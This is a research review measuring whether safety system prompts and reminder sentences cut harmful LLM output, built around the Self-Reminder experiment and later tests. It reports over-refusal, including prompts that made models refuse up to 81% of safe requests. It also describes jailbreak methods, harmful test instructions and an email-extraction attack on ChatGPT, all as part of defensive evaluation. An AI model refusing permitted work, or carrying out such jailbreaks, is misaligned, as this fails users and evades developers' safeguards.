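# Do safety system prompts and reminder sentences reduce harmful or copyright-infringing output, and by how much?

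## What are safety system prompts and reminder sentences, and how is their effect measured?

A safety system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to steer the model away from harmful or copyright-infringing output. A reminder sentence is a short safety instruction that the developer puts in the system prompt, around the user's message, or later in the conversation. Both are written in ordinary language, and the model receives them along with every request, but neither changes the model itself. Companies that sell access to models recommend such sentences, partly because anyone can write and revise them, but experiments are needed to show whether they work and how well.

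### How a chat model receives its input

A language model continues text. To turn one into a chatbot, an application labels each message in a sequence with a role and has the model write the next message. OpenAI (2024) lists the roles in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave: "platform" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" (formerly "system") for those from whoever built the application, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. The text in the developer role is the system prompt, which Anthropic describes on its Transparency Hub as standing instructions.

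The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of text, so any priority between them has to come from training. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of research and policy on system-level instructions, gives an example in which the system prompt forbids content about real public figures and the user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. A model that ranks the developer above the user should refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the Chain of Command. The model's provider, the developer and a user who saves preferences can all add to the same set of instructions, often without being able to see one another's text.

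Training also makes a model refuse some requests before anyone adds a reminder. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on what good and bad replies look like. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models refuse, reports that this later training substantially improves models' resistance to harmful requests but can also make them refuse harmless requests that merely contain risky-looking words. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, for example, the model should not list shoplifting methods for someone who wants to steal, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards, but the public uses the version that has them. A reminder sentence is therefore usually added to a model that already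 refuses many requests, and its effect is only what it adds to those refusals.

### Kinds of reminder

The vaguest kind of safety prompt appeals to responsibility in general. One of the 20 system prompts in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts change a model's computation, reads "Never provide harmful, unethical, or illegal information." The 2024 edition of Anthropic's advice to developers, *Mitigating jailbreaks & prompt injections*, has a similar sample prompt that invokes "strict ethical guidelines". The model has to determine which requests such prompts cover.

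A specific rule names the topics it covers or the conditions for declining. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* offers a template that lists twelve categories, from sexual content to firearms, and gives the exact sentence the model should use to decline. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared three levels of precision: a vague priority, an explicit condition for declining, and an explicit condition with a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure.

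Unlike instructions about dangerous topics, instructions about copyright restrict the wording of a reply. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, the current version of the same advice, includes a sample system prompt for an invented company with a general line about respecting the intellectual property rights of others. A developer who wanted a specific rule might write that the model must not reproduce more than a sentence of any published book or lyric. Under either instruction, if a user asks for the opening chapter of a protected novel, the model can summarise the chapter but has to avoid matching its wording.

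The placement of the safety text also varies. Self-Reminder, a method Xie and colleagues published in 2023, puts a responsibility sentence before and after the user's query. Most of the vendors' samples go in the system prompt.

### Who recommends these sentences, and who doubts them

Google Cloud tells developers that, in its testing, well-crafted instructions were in many situations "often more effective than safety filters" at producing safe output, and that instructions can supplement or replace filters. A filter is a separate check that blocks a harmful reply but, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, does not directly influence the model's behaviour. Google gives no figures with this claim, and does not name the models or requests it tested or report how many harmless replies each method prevented.

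In *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions*, Google product managers Ahmed and Iyer (2025) warn that system instructions are in theory more vulnerable to jailbreaks than filters are. They add that instructions can make a model overly cautious on borderline topics, and that a complicated safety instruction may lower overall output quality. They recommend using both filters and instructions. If "avoid dangerous content" makes the model avoid too many subjects, they suggest narrower wording about violence or illegal drugs.

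Anthropic lists the system prompt as one of four measures against hostile users. The others are a small model that screens incoming messages, a filter for known attack patterns, and throttling or banning repeat offenders. In the 2024 edition of its advice, Anthropic said that developers who combine its strategies can "significantly reduce" the risk of jailbreaks. This claim is about their combined effect, so it doesn't show how much the sentences in the system prompt contribute. Microsoft publishes template sentences that developers can paste into their system prompts.

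In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) object to relying on such text. They argue that a written instruction records what the developer intends but does not establish what the model will do, so a regulator who approves a system because of its prompt certifies only an intention. They want assessors to test outputs, count needless refusals as well as unsafe replies, and repeat the tests whenever the prompt or its setting changes. This matters in practice because, they note, a US executive order of July 2025 lets vendors cite their system prompt as evidence that a model meets a federal procurement principle, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers give the prompt to evaluators.

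The review narrowed 923 records to 287 papers and sorted the claims in them. Some papers report that explicit statements of values reduce unsafe output, while others report models that stay unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety directives. The review concludes from this that policymakers risk a "false sense of control". Because it does not pool effect sizes, it is good evidence that researchers disagree but poor evidence of how much such statements reduce unsafe output.

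The critics agree that system prompts can strongly influence a model's output. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) starts from this premise, and the Tech Policy Press essay describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, made false claims about a "white genocide" after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. They question whether a given sentence has the effect its writer intended, and whether it will have the same effect on the next model. Like the critics, Google Cloud advises developers to test different wordings and keep monitoring the replies.

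### Three test situations and two rates

Researchers test reminders in three situations, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

- **Plain harmful requests.** The user asks openly for something the model should refuse. A model with good safety training already refuses most of these.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** The user writes the message so as to get round the model's safeguards. More attempts may succeed, so a reminder has more to prevent, but it also has to compete with text whose author designed it to defeat instructions.
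- **Requests that draw out memorised text.** The user asks for, or begins to quote, a passage from the training data. The researcher then compares the reply with the original and measures how much of it the model has copied.

The main measure for harmful requests, plain or jailbroken, is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of these requests that the model fulfils. Studies also call it the attack success, acceptance or violation rate, and some report its complement, a refusal or "safety" rate. The second measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For example, an over-cautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

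A percentage reduction means little without the starting rate. For example, two hypothetical models each receive the same 1,000 harmful requests, once without a reminder and once with it.

| | Fulfilled without reminder | Fulfilled with reminder | Relative fall | Absolute fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 100 | 75% | 30 percentage points |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 75% | 0.6 percentage points |

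The reminder cut harmful compliance by three quarters in both models, but this prevented 300 harmful replies in Model A and only six in Model B, where the count fell from eight to two. Suppose the reminder also makes each model refuse 20 more out of 1,000 harmless requests. That trade looks worthwhile for Model A, but Model B loses more than three useful answers for every harmful one prevented. Model B's drop may also be due to chance. If the reminder had no effect, ten harmful replies would still split at least as unevenly as eight to two about one time in nine.

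Several current models resemble Model B on plain requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break its usage policy and refused 0.08% of harmless requests. Its successor, Opus 4.5, responded harmlessly to 99.78% of the violating requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, called that test saturated and focused on refusals of harmless requests, which had reached 0.23%. A perfect reminder could improve the harmless-response rate by at most 0.22 percentage points. That limit applies only to this set of requests, and clever jailbreaks can leave far more room for improvement.

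### What a fair test needs

Measuring a sentence's effect requires at least comparing responses to the same requests with and without it. Gupta and Tanwisuth held the requests fixed and varied only the system prompt, using three wordings for each condition so that no result depended on a single wording. Comparing a finished product with the bare model is weaker, because any difference reflects the whole system prompt and cannot isolate one sentence in it. For example, Anthropic publishes results from an evaluation of political even-handedness both for claude.ai with its system prompt and for Claude without one.

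Tests should include harmless requests as well, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. XSTest, a widely used set, pairs 250 safe requests that look unsafe with 200 unsafe ones that use similar phrasing. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on psychologically informed refusals, reports that its safety prompt raised a base model's refusals of the unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% (39 more requests) and of the safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0% (27 more). A study that tested only the unsafe requests would have reported the gain of 19.5 points and missed the increase in refusals of safe ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a safety prompt improved safety in all three models tested, but its effect on 100 harmless but sensitive queries differed from model to model. Researchers can also use the two refusal rates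 to examine whether a reminder makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (its discriminability, d′) or only changes its overall tendency to refuse (its response criterion, c).

Any extra text may change a model's replies, so comparing a safety sentence with no sentence at all cannot show whether its content mattered. Experimenters can address this with a control sentence, which is neutral, similar in length and put in the same place. *PsychoSafe* compared its safety prompt with both a generic helpful-assistant prompt and no prompt. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of models that operate software tools, uses the same base prompt in every condition and adds nothing to it in the neutral one, so the neutral condition does not control for length. A third condition helps a little because it adds a passage about as long as the safety passage, but that passage urges the model to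 use its tools freely.

Finally, a judge, usually another language model, decides which replies count as refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply, so that the system prompt could not sway it, and had it label each reply three times. One human rater also labelled 105 replies and agreed with the judge on 72, or 68.6% (Cohen's κ = 0.564, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Most disagreements concerned replies that gave limited, safe help. Errors that are equally common with and without a reminder mainly make its effect harder to detect. But a reminder may well push a model towards limited, safe help, and the judge would then err more often with the reminder than without it, which can distort the measured effect.

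Studies also define refusal differently. The *PsychoSafe* figures include partial refusals, while the over-refusal figures in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* include only complete ones. A reply that answers half the question therefore raises the rate in the first study but not in the second, so comparing conditions within a study is far more reliable than comparing percentages across studies.

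## How large was the effect in the first Self-Reminder experiment?

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a short reminder before and after the user's message could make ChatGPT resist jailbreak prompts. The rate of harmful compliance on their test set fell by almost 48 percentage points, from 67.21% to 19.34%. They also tested GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2, and Vicuna, a chatbot other developers built from an earlier Llama model with little emphasis on safety. The rate fell by 9 to 17 points in those three models.

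### The reminder and the reasons for expecting it to work

The text before the user's message begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and then asks for a responsible answer. The text after the message repeats the quoted sentence with "Remember" in front. The reminder names no specific topics and doesn't tell the model to refuse. Xie and colleagues call the wrapper a system prompt, although half of it comes after the user's text. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reused the wording, with the first half in the system prompt and the second half after the user's message, and changed "ChatGPT" to "AI" to suit other models.

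Self-Reminder borrows an idea from psychology, that people can use reminders to keep to an intention or control an impulse. Xie and colleagues also noticed that many jailbreak prompts work by telling the model that it is in a special mode with different rules. They reasoned that text wrapped around the user's message could likewise put the model in a responsible mode first. Earlier studies had found that models can check and correct some of their own answers, which suggested that ChatGPT might apply standards it had already learned if prompted.

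The experiment tests whether the reminder works, but it can't confirm this explanation of why. The model was trained to follow instructions and may simply be treating the reminder as another one. The experiment also didn't test a neutral sentence in place of the reminder, so some of the effect might have come from adding any text at all. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that how the model reasons, with or without the reminder, is still unknown.

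### The test set and the scoring

The jailbreak prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a public website that listed 76 of them. The researchers dropped two that needed manual editing for each task, tried the rest on ChatGPT without the reminder, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time. They combined each of these with ten malicious instructions to make 580 test items. Each model answered every item five times with the reminder and five times without it, for a total of 5,800 replies per model.

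Five of the instructions are requests for misinformation and five are for what the researchers call "toxic" content. The supplement to an earlier preprint of the paper, *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”*, lists the topics. The misinformation topics include the supposed benefits of eating glass, a rumour about the basketball player Stephen Curry and a claim that Citibank will soon go bankrupt. The toxic requests include a phishing email, a blackmail letter and an advertisement for illegal drugs.

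To score so many replies, the researchers used two automatic checks and read the replies on which the checks disagreed. One check looked for a marker word that the researchers had asked the model to include, and the other had ChatGPT classify the reply. The researchers also labelled 200 replies per condition by hand. The checks agreed on about 90% of these, and when they agreed, they were right more than 98% of the time.

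Asking for the marker changed the request and made the reminder look more effective. In a sample of the data, Xie and colleagues found that the reminder reduced ChatGPT's harmful compliance from 68.89% to 19.63% when the instructions asked for the marker, and from 65.74% to 22.04% when they did not. They judged the marker's influence insignificant. But the reminder's apparent effect was 49.3 points with the marker and 43.7 without it, so the published 48 points is probably a few points too high.

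### Three ways to measure the same result

In the table below, the two columns of rates are Xie and colleagues' averages. The other columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 47.9 | 71.2% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 15.4 | 76.8% | 0.20 |
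| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 9.2 | 64.9% | 0.32 |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 17.1 | 19.7% | 0.35 |

The odds of harmful compliance are the share of requests the model fulfils divided by the share it does not. Without the reminder, ChatGPT fulfilled 67.21% of requests, which gives odds of 2.05 (67.21 / 32.79). With the reminder, it fulfilled 19.34%, which gives odds of 0.24 (19.34 / 80.66). The odds ratio is the odds with the reminder divided by the odds without it, or about 0.12. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and a lower ratio means a larger reduction.

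The models rank differently on each measure. ChatGPT has the largest fall in percentage points and Llama-2 the smallest. GPT-4 has the largest relative fall, because the reminder prevented more than three quarters of its few harmful replies. By odds ratio, ChatGPT is first again, GPT-4 is second, and the other two are almost level. Vicuna's rank changes the most, from second in percentage points to last on the other two measures. Xie and colleagues write that Vicuna benefits less than the other models, which they attribute to its lack of training in human values, but this is not true in percentage points.

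Relative changes also depend on which outcome the researcher counts. Vicuna's harmful replies fell by only a fifth, but the share of harmful requests it did not fulfil more than doubled, from 13.31% to 30.38%. For GPT-4 that share rose by less than a fifth, from 80.00% to 95.35%. A researcher who reported this share as a "safety rate" could present Vicuna as a success and GPT-4 as a minor improvement, using the same replies. The handbook of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, warns that swapping the outcomes can change a relative effect substantially. The swap only reverses the sign of a difference in percentage points and inverts an odds ratio.

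The drop in percentage points is the most useful figure for a developer, but it can't exceed the starting rate, which was only 14.17% for Llama-2. Odds ratios are better for comparing models with very different starting rates, but they are easy to misread. A reader who mistook ChatGPT's odds ratio of 0.12 for a ratio of rates would think the reminder prevented 88% of harmful replies, when it prevented 71%.

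### Misinformation and overtly toxic requests

Averaging the published results over the five instructions of each type gives these harmful-compliance rates:

| Model | Misinformation, without → with | Toxic content, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 80.3% → 24.5% | 54.1% → 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 37.9% → 9.3% | 2.1% → 0.0% |
| Llama-2 | 22.0% → 8.1% | 6.3% → 1.9% |
| Vicuna | 87.9% → 73.0% | 85.4% → 66.3% |

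Xie and colleagues conclude that toxic requests are easier to identify and defend against. They suggest that the models' original training may have concentrated on such requests, and that words like "blackmail" make them easier to recognize. The models fulfilled fewer toxic requests than misinformation requests in every condition, but most of that gap existed without the reminder. In ChatGPT, the reminder reduced misinformation by more points (55.8) than toxic content (39.9), although the relative reduction was slightly larger for toxic content.

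GPT-4 fulfilled only about 2% of the toxic requests without the reminder and none with it, so about 93% of its overall improvement came from misinformation requests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a reminder helps GPT-4 refuse to write a phishing email, because GPT-4 nearly always refused toxic requests already.

### Effects on harmless requests

To check for side effects, the researchers ran ChatGPT on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Four scores rose with the reminder and four fell. The largest gain was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (79.88 to 82.64). The largest loss was in deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (72.90 to 69.03). Xie and colleagues think the reminder makes ChatGPT reason more cautiously, which may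 lead it to choose "neither" too often. On four other tests of summarising, translating and answering questions, no score changed by more than 1.4 points.

These results are reassuring about general ability, but they provide almost no evidence about over-refusal, because the tasks do not sound risky. The researchers give only a few examples of harmless requests that sound risky, in the preprint's supplement. With the reminder, ChatGPT still explained how to buy a gun or marijuana legally in California, but it added warnings and statements about its own responsibility. Its answer on guns also left out the minimum ages and proof of residency, which it included without the reminder. Xie and colleagues concede that the added statements may annoy users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) later measured over-refusal under Self-Reminder and found that it varied widely between models and sets of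 requests.

### Changes to placement and wording

Xie and colleagues also tried each half of the reminder alone on ChatGPT. Neither half worked as well as the two together, and the text before the query worked better than the text after it. They guess that training examples often open by telling the model what it is, so a model gives extra weight to an identity stated at the start. But using both halves also adds safety text, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of surrounding the query from the benefit of repeating the instruction.

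Tone made a small difference. Versions worded as reminders, warnings or praise all reduced harmful compliance, and praise did slightly better than the others. The researchers also had ChatGPT write five reminders, and all five helped. The effect on ChatGPT therefore does not depend on one particular wording.

The researchers then used GPT-4 to improve the reminders automatically. In each round, GPT-4 analysed attacks that had succeeded, suggested why the reminder had failed and rewrote it. They used a separate set of 370 items for this, combining 37 other jailbreak prompts with ten other instructions, so that GPT-4 could not tailor the wording to the test. The final version reduced harmful compliance substantially further. Unlike the original, it includes an instruction to "refuse any requests that involve harmful or misleading content". But the procedure scored reminders only on stopping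 attacks, so it could have selected one that made ChatGPT refuse far too many harmless requests.

### Attacks designed with the reminder in mind

An adaptive attack is written to defeat a particular defence that the attacker knows about. Xie and colleagues wrote two against the reminder and report that it was generally robust to both, although the attacks' success varied with their wording. This is limited evidence, because they also invented the defence, and a determined attacker would try many more attacks.

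A separate experiment on private data suggests that the reminder is much weaker against more elaborate attacks. The researchers tried to get ChatGPT to reveal email addresses from a public collection of messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. For 100 addresses at the company's own domain, they recorded how often ChatGPT gave an address at all:

| Type of request | Without reminder | With reminder | Fall in percentage points |
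|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Single jailbreak prompt | 62.6% | 21.0% | 41.6 |
| Multistep jailbreak | 93.2% | 80.0% | 13.2 |

The model and the reminder were the same throughout, so the difference in the reminder's effect comes from the attack. ChatGPT hardly ever answered the plain request, so the reminder had almost nothing to prevent. The multistep attack mostly succeeded even with the reminder. Many of the addresses were wrong, but the share of correct ones followed the same pattern. The reminder reduced it from 37.0% to 9.6% under the single jailbreak prompt, but only from 56.0% to 46.4% under the multistep attack.

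### How far the headline result carries

The researchers discarded 16 jailbreak prompts because each succeeded no more than 20% of the time, which raised ChatGPT's starting rate. Putting them back would lower that rate from 67% to between 53% and 57%. The reminder's effect would still be large, but it would fall from 48 points to between 38 and 42, assuming the reminder did not make any of those 16 prompts more successful. The selection also complicates comparisons between models, because the researchers chose the prompts for their success against ChatGPT alone. GPT-4 might have started well above 20% on prompts chosen for their success against it.

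The average is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because it comes from only ten instructions. Xie and colleagues report extremely small p-values, about 3 in 10 trillion for ChatGPT, meaning that a difference this large would almost never arise by chance if the reminder did nothing. But those tests compare five runs of the same 580 items, so they measure only how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the same requests are repeated. Other requests could give quite different results. Even among these ten instructions, the fall ranged from 25.5 points for one toxic instruction to 69.0 for one about misinformation. If the ten were a random sample of malicious instructions, the average fall for all such instructions would plausibly lie between about 38 and 57 points, but they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

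The models are also long out of date. The ChatGPT version in the experiment dates from March 2023, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* gives January 2025 as its scheduled retirement date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 version, and December 2026 for the original GPT-5. Llama-2 and Vicuna are still available to download, so other researchers can repeat that half of the experiment. But the 48-point fall was measured on the old ChatGPT version, where two thirds of these attacks succeeded without a reminder.

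## How large is the effect in later tests on harmful requests?

In later tests, the effect of adding safety text to a chat ranged from a slight rise in harmful compliance to a fall of 56 percentage points. Self-Reminder made almost no difference on average when five small models received plain harmful requests. An instruction to consider hidden harm worked far better on requests whose purpose was hard to see. In a large trial of advice on personal problems, GPT-4o gave so little harmful advice that safety instructions had almost nothing to prevent.

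### Self-Reminder without jailbreaks

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* compared 11 defences on six small open-weight models. The researchers sent the models the unsafe requests from XSTest without any jailbreak. GPT-4o-mini labelled each reply as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the researchers checked a sample of 200 labels by hand. They left Gemma-2-9B out of the Self-Reminder test because it doesn't support system prompts.

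The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each remaining model accepted, and the share of XSTest's safe requests that it refused outright. The averages are simple means of the five rows.

| Model | Unsafe accepted, without reminder | Unsafe accepted, with reminder | Change in points | Safe refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.09% | 21.00% | +2.91 | 6.8% → 9.6% |
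| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.50% | 3.00% | −4.50 | 4.8% → 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.00% | 27.78% | −0.22 | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.50% | 33.50% | +2.00 | 0.8% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.00% | 18.50% | +3.50 | 8.0% → 2.4% |
| Average | 20.02% | 20.76% | +0.74 | 4.2% → 5.5% |

The paper reverses XSTest's counts, listing 250 unsafe requests and 200 safe ones. Its percentages fit 200 unsafe requests, since Llama's starting rate of 7.50% is 15 out of 200 but would be 18.75 out of 250.

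Together, the five models accepted 200 of about 1,000 unsafe requests without the reminder and 207 with it. A difference of seven could easily be chance. If the replies were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average change would run from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. The test therefore doesn't show that Self-Reminder makes models less safe, but it does rule out an average effect close to ChatGPT's 48-point fall for these models and requests.

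Llama accepted 15 unsafe requests without the reminder and six with it, which is the result least likely to be due to chance. With the reminder, it also refused about 17 more safe requests, nearly two for each harmful answer it avoided. Qwen accepted seven more unsafe requests with the reminder and refused about 14 fewer safe ones. On everyday questions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, the rate of outright refusals changed by less than two percentage points in every model.

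The reminder reduced performance more in mathematics, which the researchers tested on three of the models. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 81% to 48%. Qwen's fell from 80% to 75%, and Mistral's fell by only one point. On harder multiple-choice mathematics questions, the three models lost between 6 and 28 points. Their scores for following precise instructions hardly changed. Xie and colleagues found no losses on this scale in ChatGPT, but they tested language tasks, not mathematics.

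Phi had room to improve, so a low starting rate does not explain why the reminder failed to make it safer. It accepted 31.50% of the unsafe requests without the reminder, compared with 20.00% for GPT-4 in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The reminder removed three quarters of GPT-4's harmful replies but none of Phi's. Safety text can increase refusals of XSTest's unsafe requests, since a differently worded prompt in *PsychoSafe* raised one model's refusals of them by 19.5 points.

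### The same reminder against jailbreaks

Self-Reminder does better on similar models when the requests come as jailbreak prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues compared it with their own defence, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, a successor to the Qwen model above. They combined 808 harmful requests with 12 known jailbreaks and tested on half of the resulting 9,696 prompts. Every defence they tried, including Self-Reminder, made the models safer.

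Their safety score measures how much a reply helps with the harmful request, not how often the model complies, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages above. They also chose jailbreaks that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one model, so there was plenty of harmful output for the defences to prevent.

They also changed the reminder in two ways. They put all of it before the request, although Xie and colleagues had found that text on both sides worked best. They also picked one of several wordings at random for each prompt, and some of these told the model to disregard other instructions. That instruction could well have weakened the reminder, so the test may understate how well the original wording works.

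Self-Reminder made Llama-3.1-8B safer in both studies. Results for the Qwen models were less consistent, as it helped the newer model against jailbreaks but didn't help the older one on plain requests. One possible reason is that a model that accepts a plain harmful request has often failed to recognise it as harmful, and a general appeal to responsibility doesn't correct that. A jailbreak prompt can make a model accept a request it would normally refuse, and a reminder of its usual standards may restore the refusal. Neither study tests this explanation.

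### Prompts that do more than remind

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* also tests four other defences that change the text the model receives. In-Context Defense adds examples of safe replies. PriorityGoal adds a long instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Intention Analysis has the model work out what the user wants before it answers, and Self-Defend has it check the request for harm first. The averages below cover the same five models as before, which accepted 20.0% of unsafe requests with no defence.

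| Method | Unsafe accepted, average | Best change in any model | Worst change in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 20.8% | −4.5 (Llama) | +3.5 (Qwen) |
| In-Context Defense | 19.2% | −5.5 (Phi) | +7.0 (Mistral) |
| PriorityGoal | 14.0% | −24.0 (Phi) | +18.1 (Llama) |
| Intention Analysis | 8.7% | −24.5 (Phi) | −5.5 (Llama) |
| Self-Defend | 2.7% | −29.5 (Phi) | −6.0 (Llama) |

Only the two methods that make the model examine the request before answering reduced acceptance of harmful requests in all five models. Phi improved by more than 20 points under three of the methods tested, so a general inability to refuse does not explain why Self-Reminder failed on it.

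A result from one model can badly mislead a developer who uses another. PriorityGoal was the best defence on DeepSeek, where it cut acceptance from 18.09% to 7.50%. But on Llama, the safest of the five models to begin with, acceptance more than tripled, from 7.50% to 25.63%.

The amount of added text doesn't explain the ranking either. For DeepSeek, PriorityGoal lengthened the average input by nearly 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), Self-Defend by about 100 and Self-Reminder by about 45. Yet Self-Defend was far more effective than PriorityGoal on average.

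Self-Defend succeeded, but it made the models refuse too many safe requests to be useful for most chatbots. The five models refused an average of 41% of XSTest's safe requests with Self-Defend, compared with 4% with no defence. Mistral refused 81%. Intention Analysis caused fewer refusals of safe requests. In the four models other than DeepSeek, it raised the average rate of outright refusals from 3.5% to 11.0%.

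### Requests whose harm the model has to infer

Safety text can have a very large effect when it tells a model to look for something it tends to miss. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* split each of 100 harmful requests into incomplete parts and scattered them through texts of up to 64,000 tokens. It also tested a short version with no surrounding text. In every version the user's final question was neutral, so the model could identify the harmful aim only by combining the parts.

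Without a safety prompt, when 15 models had to piece together the harmful request themselves, an average of 55% of their replies were safe in the short version and 42% in the longest. When the researchers included the request in full, the average was at least 95% at every length. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, almost always pieced together harmless requests divided in the same way, so difficulty with the puzzle does not account for the lower figures.

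The researchers then gave three models a system prompt that asked them to consider the potential harm of the combined information before replying. The averages below cover nine conditions with 100 requests each. The paper reports the share of safe replies, which the table converts to harmful compliance.

| Model | Harmful compliance, without → with | Change in points | Least safe condition, without → with | Harmless requests refused, without → with |
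|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 32% → 3% | −29 | 60% → 5% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% → 24% | −56 | 87% → 33% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% → 1% | −22 | 33% → 0% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

(GPT-5.2's change is 22 points before rounding.)

GPT-4.1 improved by more points than ChatGPT did under Self-Reminder, but it had the most room to improve and still fulfilled about a quarter of the requests. The other two models almost stopped fulfilling them. These figures apply only to requests that the models had to infer. When the request appeared in full, GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5.2 were already safe at least 98% of the time, so the same prompt could have improved their scores by at most two points.

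GPT-oss-20b's reasoning suggests why such a prompt might help. The researchers read the model's reasoning in tests with texts of 16,000 tokens and no safety prompt. When they set it to reason briefly, it combined the parts without recognising the result as harmful in 73% of its replies. With the longest reasoning, that share fell to 13%, and safe replies rose from 7% to 76%. A prompt that asks the model to check for harm may lead to some of the same checking, but this is only a plausible guess because the researchers did not examine the model's reasoning with the safety prompt in place.

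The scoring may overstate the prompt's effect. A judge model graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as harmful. A reply that contained much of the harmful material but scored below 5 therefore counted as safe, so some of the improvement could come from less complete harmful answers rather than refusals. The grades were at least consistent across judges, since three independent judge models agreed almost perfectly.

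The prompt was also written for this specific weakness. A developer who had not anticipated it would probably write something more general, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. It also didn't compare the prompt with a neutral sentence, though it seems very unlikely that just any extra text would change GPT-4.1's result by 56 points.

To measure over-refusal, the researchers tested 100 harmless but sensitive queries at three text lengths, which gave 300 replies per model. With the safety prompt, outright refusals rose from seven to 40 for GPT-5.2 and from 14 to 35 for GPT-oss-20b, but fell from ten to five for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 became both safer and slightly more willing to help, while GPT-5.2 gained 22 points of safety and lost 11 points of helpfulness. If a developer weighed harmful replies and needless refusals equally, and users sent GPT-5.2 only harmful requests and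 sensitive harmless ones, the prompt would reduce errors overall only if about a third or more of the requests were harmful. The share is surely far lower in most products.

Extra safety training increased refusals of harmless requests more than the prompt did, in a test on another model. The researchers compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with two versions that other teams had trained further for safety. The original model gave safe replies to only 34% of the inferred requests, and the other two gave safe replies to 82% and 55%. But the original refused 1.6% of safe XSTest requests, while the other two refused 41.2% and 36.4%. The prompt test used different models and harmless requests, so the increases in refusals aren't directly comparable. Still, these results give no reason to assume that training separates harmful from harmless requests more precisely than a well-targeted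 prompt does.

### Advice on personal problems

Harmful advice in ordinary conversation is a different problem, because the user often has no harmful purpose and the model has no obvious request to refuse. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 participants to represent the UK population, and each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

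The researchers varied the system prompt for the advice conversations in three ways: how much safety text it contained, whether it asked for actionable advice, and whether it included personal details about the participant. Half of the conversations had a minimal safety prompt, and half had a fuller one that drew on methods from psychological therapy. The trial therefore compares more safety text with less, and can't show the effect of the minimal prompt itself.

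A separate model screened every message from GPT-4o before the participant saw it. The researchers had trained this model on the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and it separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy in their tests. The system discarded each flagged message and generated another. After the trial, the researchers read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the screening, 22 participants would have received at least one such message.

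The fuller safety prompt had no detectable effect on the rate of harmful advice. The estimate was a slight increase (0.22), but the 95% interval included zero (−0.12 to 0.77). Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on the safety of the advice.

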